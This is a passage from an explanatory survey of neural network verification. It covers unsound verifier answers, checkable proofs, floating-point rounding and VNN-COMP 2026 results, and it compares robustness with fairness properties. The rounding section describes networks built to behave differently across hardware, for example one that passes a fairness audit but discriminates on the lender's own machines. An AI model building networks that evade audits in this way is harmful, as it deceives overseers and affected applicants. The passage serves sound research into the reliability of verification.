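Verifiers are large programs, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. People usually look for wrong answers by comparing tools, but this works only if at least one tool finds a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou answered yes to every question in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

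Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples chosen in advance. The training had two conflicting goals: to misclassify the chosen inputs, and to classify correctly whatever a PGD attack found nearby. Correcting the network for a new attack often undid earlier corrections, so they trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. They then discarded every counterexample that a much stronger attack, with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input.

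Any tool that answers yes to one of these 206 questions is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. On one of these networks, both tools reported all nine false properties as proved when they split on neurons. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library treated the distance from one window to the next as equal to the window's width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because they shared it. The library's developers have since fixed it.

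The 2023 version of Marabou gave wrong answers to 29 of 30 questions about three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is still unknown. Zhou and colleagues found no case where PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou wrongly answered yes, but this is reassuring only for the kinds of layers in their networks.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of SoundnessBench in which every property was false, so a verifier that answered yes probably had a bug. A participant who knew this could avoid errors by never answering yes. The 2026 version also contains true properties, and several tools proved 14 of its 60 properties. SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, has equal numbers of true and false properties, so it can expose both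 wrong yes answers and wrong no answers.

### Proofs that another program can check

Test problems with known answers help developers find bugs in a verifier, but they don't show a lender whether its "yes" for a particular network is correct. To show that, the verifier can produce a proof, which a separate program can check. The user then needs to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

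The proof that the loan network approves everyone with an income of at least 0.625 can take this form. It splits on the second neuron, and in each case it combines the limits on the inputs to rule out a score below 0.25:

- If the second neuron is off, the score is 2x − d. Multiplying x ≥ 0.625 by 2 and adding −d ≥ −1 gives 2x − d ≥ 0.25, which rules out a violation.
- If it is on, the score is x − 0.2s. Multiplying −s ≥ −1 by 0.2 and adding x ≥ 0.625 gives x − 0.2s ≥ 0.425, which also rules out a violation.

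The proof consists of one split and a few multipliers. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list of linear conditions has no solution.

Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to record such multipliers as it runs. Each proof is a tree that branches where Marabou splits on a neuron, and each leaf holds the multipliers for one case. They tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 tests. Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than the verification.

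The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 of them, spread across 16 of the 113 proofs, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a slower constraint solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample, so Marabou's answers were right despite the faulty proofs.

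The small overhead doesn't reflect all the drawbacks of producing proofs. Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs of their steps. The proofs also don't cover the simplification Marabou performs before the search, so a bug there could go unnoticed. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues confirm that proof production slows verifiers by disabling some of their optimisations, and add that large proofs use a lot of memory. They propose proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and linking that proof to the original network, but they describe this as work in progress.

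Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a proof format that different verifiers can share. A proof lists only the combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier ruled out, without the multipliers. For the loan property, the list would have two entries, one with the second neuron off and one with it on. The checker confirms that the list covers every case, then uses a linear programming solver to confirm that no case contains a counterexample.

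Duong and colleagues' checker has about 800 lines of code. They adapted two verifiers to produce these proofs and tested the checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, some with millions of parameters. Leaving out the multipliers means the checker has to solve a linear program for every case. It uses Gurobi for this, so a bug in Gurobi could still make it accept a false proof. They suggest using several solvers to guard against this.

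Even a simple checker can contain mistakes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote the checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language and a tool for proving theorems about programs. This let them prove that the checker is correct.

Researchers can also prove that a verification method is correct before anyone runs it. Athavale and colleagues did this for TwoSafe, their global robustness verifier, and formalised the core results in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. This protects against errors in the theory, but not against programming errors like the one in auto_LiRPA, where the program silently relied on a false assumption.

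### When the deployed network rounds

A checked proof can still be wrong about the network that a lender uses. Nearly all verifiers model a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round at every step, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and an applicant has an income of 0.622, a debt of 0.994 and s = 0. The second neuron is off, so the score is x + x − d, which is exactly 0.250. If the computer works from left to right, it rounds 0.622 + 0.622 = 1.244 to 1.24. Subtracting 0.994 leaves 0.246, so the lender refuses the loan. If it subtracts the debt first, it gets 0.622 − 0.994 = −0.372. Adding 0.622 then gives 0.250, so the lender approves the loan.

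In exact arithmetic, the network approves everyone with an income of at least 0.622 and a debt of at most 0.994. A verifier would correctly report that this property holds, but the network refuses one of these applicants when the computer adds from left to right.

Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. In single precision, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Computed from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1 in single precision too.

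In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity used sums like this to build networks that behave differently on different computers. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes such a sum. The result depends on how the computer calculates, and certain results make the network give wrong answers. One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision.

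The outputs of other networks changed with the order in which the computer added numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one network was 0.11 per cent accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten at once.

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers and asked about local robustness at 100 images. A verifier passed only if it proved none of the images robust:

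| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The easy network gives wrong answers even with exact arithmetic, so a verifier that is sound for real numbers should catch it. The two harder order networks behave normally with exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues consider it luck that four tools passed the first of these, since nothing in the tools' methods guarantees it. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that verifiers should still catch it, because it is very hard to know every order a complex system might use.

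Calculating with more digits in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. The usual precaution of rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up doesn't solve it either. The limits then contain the exact result and the rounded result for the verifier's own order of addition, but Szász and colleagues prove that for some sums, adding in another order gives a result outside these limits.

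They recommend verifying the deployed network instead of its idealised version. This is practical only under strong assumptions about the computer, such as that its order of operations, precision and rounding rule are fixed and known. Bound propagation that follows exactly the same steps would then be sound. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. They do not offer a verifier that uses either approach.

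PyRAT's developers say its analysis is sound for floating-point numbers on an ordinary processor, but they don't extend this claim to graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for large networks. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT. If PyRAT protects against rounding errors by rounding limits outwards, their theorem suggests that this protection may not cover a network that adds numbers in a different order when deployed.

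Ordinary networks don't contain neurons designed to detect which computer they are running on, so rounding should rarely change their decisions except very close to a decision boundary. The risk is greater if whoever supplies the network wants to deceive the person checking it. A lender could, in principle, submit a network that passes a fairness audit but discriminates only on the lender's own computers.

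### Methods that don't promise a proof

Some tools give up certainty to handle larger networks or answer faster. SobolBox, which is unsound by design, had 204 yes answers accepted in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers counted two of its results as incorrect, both for networks that generate images.

NNV and its successor n2v can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on sample inputs and uses the results to estimate a range that will contain a new output with a stated probability. This guarantee allows for rare counterexamples. With the lender's income floor at 0.6249, where violations are extremely rare, a guarantee that covers 99.9 per cent of applicants would be correct even though the property is false. Both tools can also use exact methods, so a user needs to know which method produced a yes.

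### How the competition decides who is right

When two tools in VNN-COMP disagree, the organisers accept the answer "no" if the tool that gave it can supply a valid counterexample. Rounding makes it harder to decide which counterexamples are valid. In earlier years, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the property being checked. With a margin of 0.0001, an applicant with an income of 0.6249 and a debt of 1 would count as having an income of at least 0.625. This applicant scores 0.2498, so it would be accepted as a counterexample to a true property. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

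In 2026, they required the input to meet the specification exactly. They then ran the network on it themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, on an ordinary processor. There were three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that answered yes gets the penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that answered yes.
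- If the output misses by more than that, the counterexample is incorrect.

For instance, an applicant who scores 0.25005 doesn't quite violate the loan property, because a violation requires a score below 0.25. A tool would get its points whether it reported this applicant as a counterexample or answered yes. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their own test run also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might be valid on one computer and not on another. Always using the same software at least makes the decision reproducible.

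An incorrect result costs 150 points, as much as 15 correct answers earn. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers for chatbots, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and still ended up with −3,270 points because of 86 incorrect ones. The totals for the regular track were:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
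| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. These totals combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. Its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and has since fixed the bug. α,β-CROWN's one error occurred on a benchmark that its own team had designed to expose such errors.

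A low total doesn't prove that a tool is reliable, because a wrong yes can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, ACT answered yes to all 200 questions in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Marabou's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound. The α,β-CROWN team screened out most images with counterexamples and warns that the remaining questions may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received full points, and its answers may all be correct, but the competition results can't confirm the 77 or more that α,β-CROWN did not prove.

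## Why is robustness the most studied property, and how far have its checks come?

VNN-COMP 2026 gives a rough picture of what researchers ask verifiers to check. It had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions in total, and each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues print descriptions of 23 of the benchmarks in the words of the people who proposed them. Sorting the benchmarks by property gives this table:

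| What the benchmark checks | Benchmarks | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to small changes in pixel values | 8 | 975 | Photographs, traffic signs, object detection |
| Robustness to changes with a real-world meaning | 3 | 1,252 | Reworded sentences, camera movement, slanted digits |
| Other rules about a single input | 9 | 620 | ACAS Xu, power grids, stability of controllers, logic puzzles |
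| Several kinds of property | 3 | 376 | Aircraft maintenance, database systems |
| Unknown, because there is no description | 7 | 395 | Malware, adaptive cruise control |

About 62 per cent of the questions concern robustness, but nearly half of those come from a single benchmark about sentences, and only 11 of the 30 benchmarks concern robustness. The sorting involves some judgement, because two benchmarks in the third row could also count as robustness. One tests whether an image generator draws a car at roughly the requested distance when its inputs vary slightly. The other is the 2026 edition of SoundnessBench, whose original version tested local robustness.

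None of the 23 descriptions is entirely about comparing two inputs, although the database benchmark includes monotonicity. Two of the benchmarks without descriptions, with 50 questions each, probably compare two runs, judging by their names. In "monotonic ACAS Xu", four tools found a counterexample for every question. In "isomorphic ACAS Xu", α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four. No benchmark's name or description mentions fairness or a protected attribute.

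Boetius and Leue wrote in 2023 that verification "almost exclusively" considered small regions around known inputs. Three years later, Fukuda and colleagues still called properties that compare several runs "much underexplored". Both groups propose methods for such properties, so they have a reason to stress the neglect. But Hadad and colleagues, who use verifiers to study the inner workings of networks, also call robustness the most studied property. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, who work on local robustness, report in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that the vast majority of work on it uses the L∞ distance.

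The field extends beyond VNN-COMP. Sasaki and colleagues report on a category of another competition, ARCH-COMP 2026, in which tools analyse a network together with the system it controls and check properties of how the whole system behaves over time.

### Why robustness attracted so much work

Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. These adversarial examples made the weakness of neural networks easy to demonstrate. They are also a security problem, because an attacker can create them deliberately. Boetius and Leue give traffic sign recognition and face recognition as examples of systems at risk. Le and Cao (2026) point out in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that robustness also matters without an attacker, because sensors are noisy.

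But publicity alone can't explain the imbalance. Unfair decisions have also caused public controversies, such as the one over Apple Card credit limits, and they didn't lead to a fairness benchmark in VNN-COMP.

Adversarial examples don't fully explain the early history of verification either. The best-known early benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists mainly of rules about flying. Four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Someone who understood collision avoidance had to write each rule, and some turned out to be wrong or debatable.

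Robustness needs no such expert, because any labelled test image gives a property once someone chooses ε. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University paired six image classifiers with 10,000 test images each, which gave 60,000 questions without anyone writing a rule. If a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers can raise ε or leave out the images that a simple method can already settle.

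Exact fairness doesn't need much expert knowledge either, since the user only has to name the protected attribute and give the range of each feature. But there is only one question for each network and attribute, and a single counterexample settles it, so the Fairify study produced 25 answers for 25 networks. Robustness is checked on many images per network, so researchers can count even a small improvement as progress, such as a new method proving 63 per cent of images robust where an older one proved 60.

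Local robustness also takes less computation to check, because a small box usually leaves fewer neurons unstable. Within 0.1 of the loan applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4, both neurons of the loan network are always positive, so the verifier has to check only one on-off pattern. If income and debt can take any value from 0 to 1, both neurons are unstable. A fairness check of the whole input space also needs two copies of the network, so it has four unstable neurons and up to 16 patterns.

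The difference in difficulty is much greater for larger networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that global robustness verifiers can't handle networks as large as local ones can. This difference and the ready supply of questions to check probably did more than publicity to make robustness the most studied property, because fairness had publicity but was harder to check and lacked such a supply.

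Researchers who study attacks have also helped by giving verifiers a quick way to find counterexamples. Using an attack, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in VNN-COMP, found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, 85 per cent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. But it proved only 544 properties, 27 per cent as many. Attacks like PGD change inputs a little at a time, which suits pixels. A protected attribute that is either 0 or 1 can't change gradually, so fairness researchers had to develop other searches, such as the concolic testing of Huang and colleagues.

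### Formats, contests and standards

Robustness questions were easy to write in VNN-LIB 1.0, but for some other properties people had to change the network, for example by merging two copies of it into one file. One benchmark compares the output of an aircraft taxiing controller with a value that depends on the input. The format couldn't express this, so the benchmark's developers added a connection that copies the input to the output. Another team had to put the sine and cosine functions of its power grid rules inside the network.

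These examples show that a determined team could get around the format. The contest also adopted VNN-LIB only in 2021, its second year. Researchers had already been building robustness verifiers for several years by then, so the format reinforced an existing preference.

The way VNN-COMP chooses its benchmarks may do the same. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for one their tools can't read. In 2026, four benchmarks existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0. All four went to the extended track, and between two and five tools scored points on each. However, every benchmark in a track carries the same weight. The 1,080 questions about sentences together count as much as the 12 questions in the smallest benchmark, so a team can't win by being good at robustness alone.

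Standards give developers another reason to study robustness. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, covers using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Researchers were already studying robustness before the standard appeared, but it may help keep their attention there.

In aviation, the demand is broader. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark of networks that estimate how long a component will last. Its description says that certification authorities expect high-assurance methods for safety-critical functions, and that assessing both the correctness and the robustness of a network is a crucial step. The benchmark accordingly has three kinds of property:

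- **Robustness:** the estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 sensor values change by 5 to 40 per cent.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the right direction when certain values shift by 5 to 20 per cent.
- **If-then rules:** sensor values in a given range must lead to an estimate in a given range.

Seven tools settled all 62 questions in this benchmark, whose networks have up to 262,000 parameters. Verifiers may therefore be able to check properties other than robustness on networks of that size.

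### How strong the tools are now

In VNN-COMP, the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. With 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the highest possible total is 2,400. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple:

| Tool | Points | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Settled, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
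| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN had also won every contest from 2021 to 2025. The same three tools led the extended track, with 600, 574 and 478 points.

An AI agent wrote much of Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed the tool over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they told the agent what they wanted and left most of the programming to it. They think its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors may be new.

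Vibecheck was one of five tools with no incorrect results in the regular track, even though people didn't write its code line by line. It also came first on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples but lost points for a wrong answer.

ACAS Xu shows how much faster verifiers have become. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed days of computing to check a single property. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Part of this speedup comes from better hardware, especially graphics processors.

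Other benchmarks remain difficult. The traffic sign benchmark uses networks in which most weights and intermediate values can only be +1 or −1, which suits them to small, low-power computers. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. These networks are also hard to attack, because PGD has no slope to follow when values jump from −1 to +1 instead of changing gradually.

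The share of questions a verifier settles is a poor measure of how robust ordinary networks are, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the questions. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs from 100 classes, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that a simple version of CROWN could prove robust. α,β-CROWN then settled 80 per cent of the remaining questions, and the figure would have been higher with the easy images included.

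### Training networks that can be proved robust

Ordinary training makes a network accurate on its training examples but does not account for the inputs around them. Adversarial training adds the worst nearby inputs that an attack can find. This makes the network harder to attack, but a verifier may still be unable to prove it robust. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective.

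The loan network shows the difference, again for the applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and s = 0, with ε = 0.1. The lowest score in this square is 0.5, so an attack finds no input below the approval threshold of 0.25 for training to correct. Interval arithmetic guarantees only a score of at least 0.1, which is below the threshold. Certified training with interval bounds would therefore keep changing the weights until the guaranteed score passes the threshold.

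One way to do this is to remove debt from both neurons. The first neuron then computes ReLU(2x), which is at least 1 in this square, and the second computes ReLU(x), which is at most 0.7. The guaranteed score rises to 0.3, so the proof succeeds. But debt now has no effect on any applicant's score. An applicant with income 0.3, debt 0.5 and s = 0 used to score 0.1 and be refused, but now scores 0.3 and gets a loan. If the refusal was correct, the network has become easier to verify but less accurate.

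Kaulen trained the six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines both approaches. One part of its training objective penalises errors on the inputs that an attack finds, though the attack can miss worse ones. The other part penalises bad interval bounds, which can be too pessimistic. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on every test image. In the table, CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs from ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones from 200 classes. An ε of 2/255 means that every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to two steps.

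| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

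Training a network to be robust to larger changes can make it much less accurate. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen trained for ε = 8/255 is 26 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images than the one for ε = 2/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN could prove the ε = 8/255 network both correct and robust on only about a third of the test images.

The timeouts make some of the results hard to compare. At ε = 2/255, the standard network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one. But if every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be 72.6 per cent for the standard network and 74.6 per cent for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN can't yet determine whether it is. Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck because a better training method is of limited use if nobody can prove the improvement. In the contest, α,β-CROWN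 settled 38 of the 60 questions that Kaulen selected from these networks.

Measuring certified accuracy also takes thousands of separate checks, so it helps if a tool can share work between images. BaVerLy, a tool by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, forms small groups of images for which the network has similar patterns of active neurons. It analyses each image's box separately through the first few layers, merges the results at a hidden layer and checks the rest of the network once for the whole group. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes one image that may have caused the failure, checks it separately and continues with the others. This was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one, and in the best case it reduced a day of computing to six hours.

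### Larger networks and transformers

The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties cover changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved every one. By comparison, the largest network on which TwoSafe proved global robustness has 500 ReLUs.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters each, but they use attention, a mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the input and then applies softmax, so good straight-line bounds are harder to find than for ReLU.

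The α,β-CROWN team made these transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing a standard operation with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT came first, with full points for all 200.

Verifiers can also handle networks that do more than classify. One benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. The property holds if, after any small change to the image, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 66 of 72 cases.

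Verification is less advanced for large language models. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by NeuralSAT's developers, works towards a set representation in the tradition of zonotopes for verifying large GPT models. None of the benchmarks described for VNN-COMP 2026 contains a network that generates text.

### The same training, different robustness

A certified accuracy figure describes one trained network, and another network from the same training procedure may behave quite differently. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Le and Cao trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their seeds, stopping each at 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

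The accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the average network was provably robust on 54.3 per cent of the images, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points. The gap between the best and the worst network was as large as 83 points. On a second dataset, where networks detect frost in images of the Martian surface, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

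Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Some of the reported improvements may therefore come from a favorable random seed.

The 28.9 points may not apply directly to those papers, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certified robustness may vary less. They also measured the variation where the results are most sensitive to ε. The average share of robust images fell from 81.6 per cent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at ε = 0.008. In that range, a slight difference in how much change two networks can tolerate produces a large difference in the percentage.

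A developer could train several networks with different seeds and keep the most robust one. The proofs for that network would be valid whatever its seed, but Le and Cao warn that its advantage may not hold on other images. They split the 100 test images into two halves. For handwritten digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.96, but for the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31.

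### Small boxes and realistic changes

The main criticism of local robustness is that it covers little of the input space. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each test image in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits to its nearest neighbour. Even the closest pair was 0.33 apart, 47 times the ε of 0.007 in Le and Cao's experiment. If new images are about as far from the test images as the test images are from one another, none will fall inside a box a verifier has checked. Boetius and Leue therefore object that local properties give no guarantee for the inputs a network will receive in use.

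Researchers who check local robustness anyway treat the test images as a sample. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that the results guarantee nothing about unseen images but say that they help designers compare networks. Using the results this way is reasonable if the test images resemble the ones the network will receive, although the results from Mars suggest that 50 images can be too few.

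When a network has few inputs, a verifier can sometimes check its entire input range. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, contains networks that certify the safety of control systems with two to six state variables. The properties must hold in every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six.

Another objection is that real changes, such as a camera moving, the light changing, or someone writing at a different angle, don't look like independent noise in every pixel. Such a change has only one or two causes but can alter many pixels by a large amount, which puts the new image far outside any small box. Checks of semantic perturbations therefore describe the cause of the change instead of limiting each pixel separately.

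The MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera movement. Its developers used a detailed 3D scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see as it moves or turns slightly. They recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement and gave the verifier the box between these limits. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The box also contains many images that no camera position would produce, because it lets every pixel vary independently. A proof for the whole box still covers the real views inside it, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never take.

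A generative network can describe the change more closely. In the distribution shift benchmark, developed by the Marabou team, one network slants an image of a digit, with a few numbers controlling how far it leans. A second network classifies the slanted image. The verifier treats the two as one network, keeps the original digit fixed and lets only the numbers vary. Six tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover every image the first network can produce from the permitted numbers. They apply to real handwriting only as far as that network imitates it well.

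Sentences need yet another approach, because a word cannot be changed by 2/255. The safeNLP benchmark uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a sentence. It covers two tasks in which mistakes could do harm. One is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other is recognising medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice.

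For each sentence, the developers produced variants by changing letters, changing words or rewording the whole sentence. They computed the embeddings of all the variants, each a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. Each property requires a small network with 128 hidden neurons to put every point in the box in the right class. The developers had trained the networks against attacks inside these boxes, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties and proved the other 418.

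A counterexample here is a point in the embedding space that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the points inside the box, and someone may phrase the same question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier. The language model that computes the embeddings could still place a harmless rewording far from the original, and the chatbot behind the filter could still give a bad answer.

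Some developers are now widening the range of properties that a single tool can check. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of NNV that can check video classifiers, networks for power grids, and malware detectors. For malware detectors, the permitted changes to a file are those an attacker could make without breaking the program, such as adding harmless data at the end.

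NNV3 can also vary a network's weights instead of its inputs. This helps developers who store weights with less precision to save memory, which rounds them slightly. When Tumlin and colleagues allowed the weights of one layer to change by as much as 8-bit storage would require, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 digit images kept their correct class, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

The new version also covers fairness, and its intended uses include credit approval and loan risk. It can check whether a decision stays the same when a protected attribute changes, and whether people with similar features get similar outcomes. It reports a "verified fairness" score, which is the share of inputs for which the tool has proved the property. These checks have the same advantage that helped robustness, because every person in a dataset provides a new case to check.
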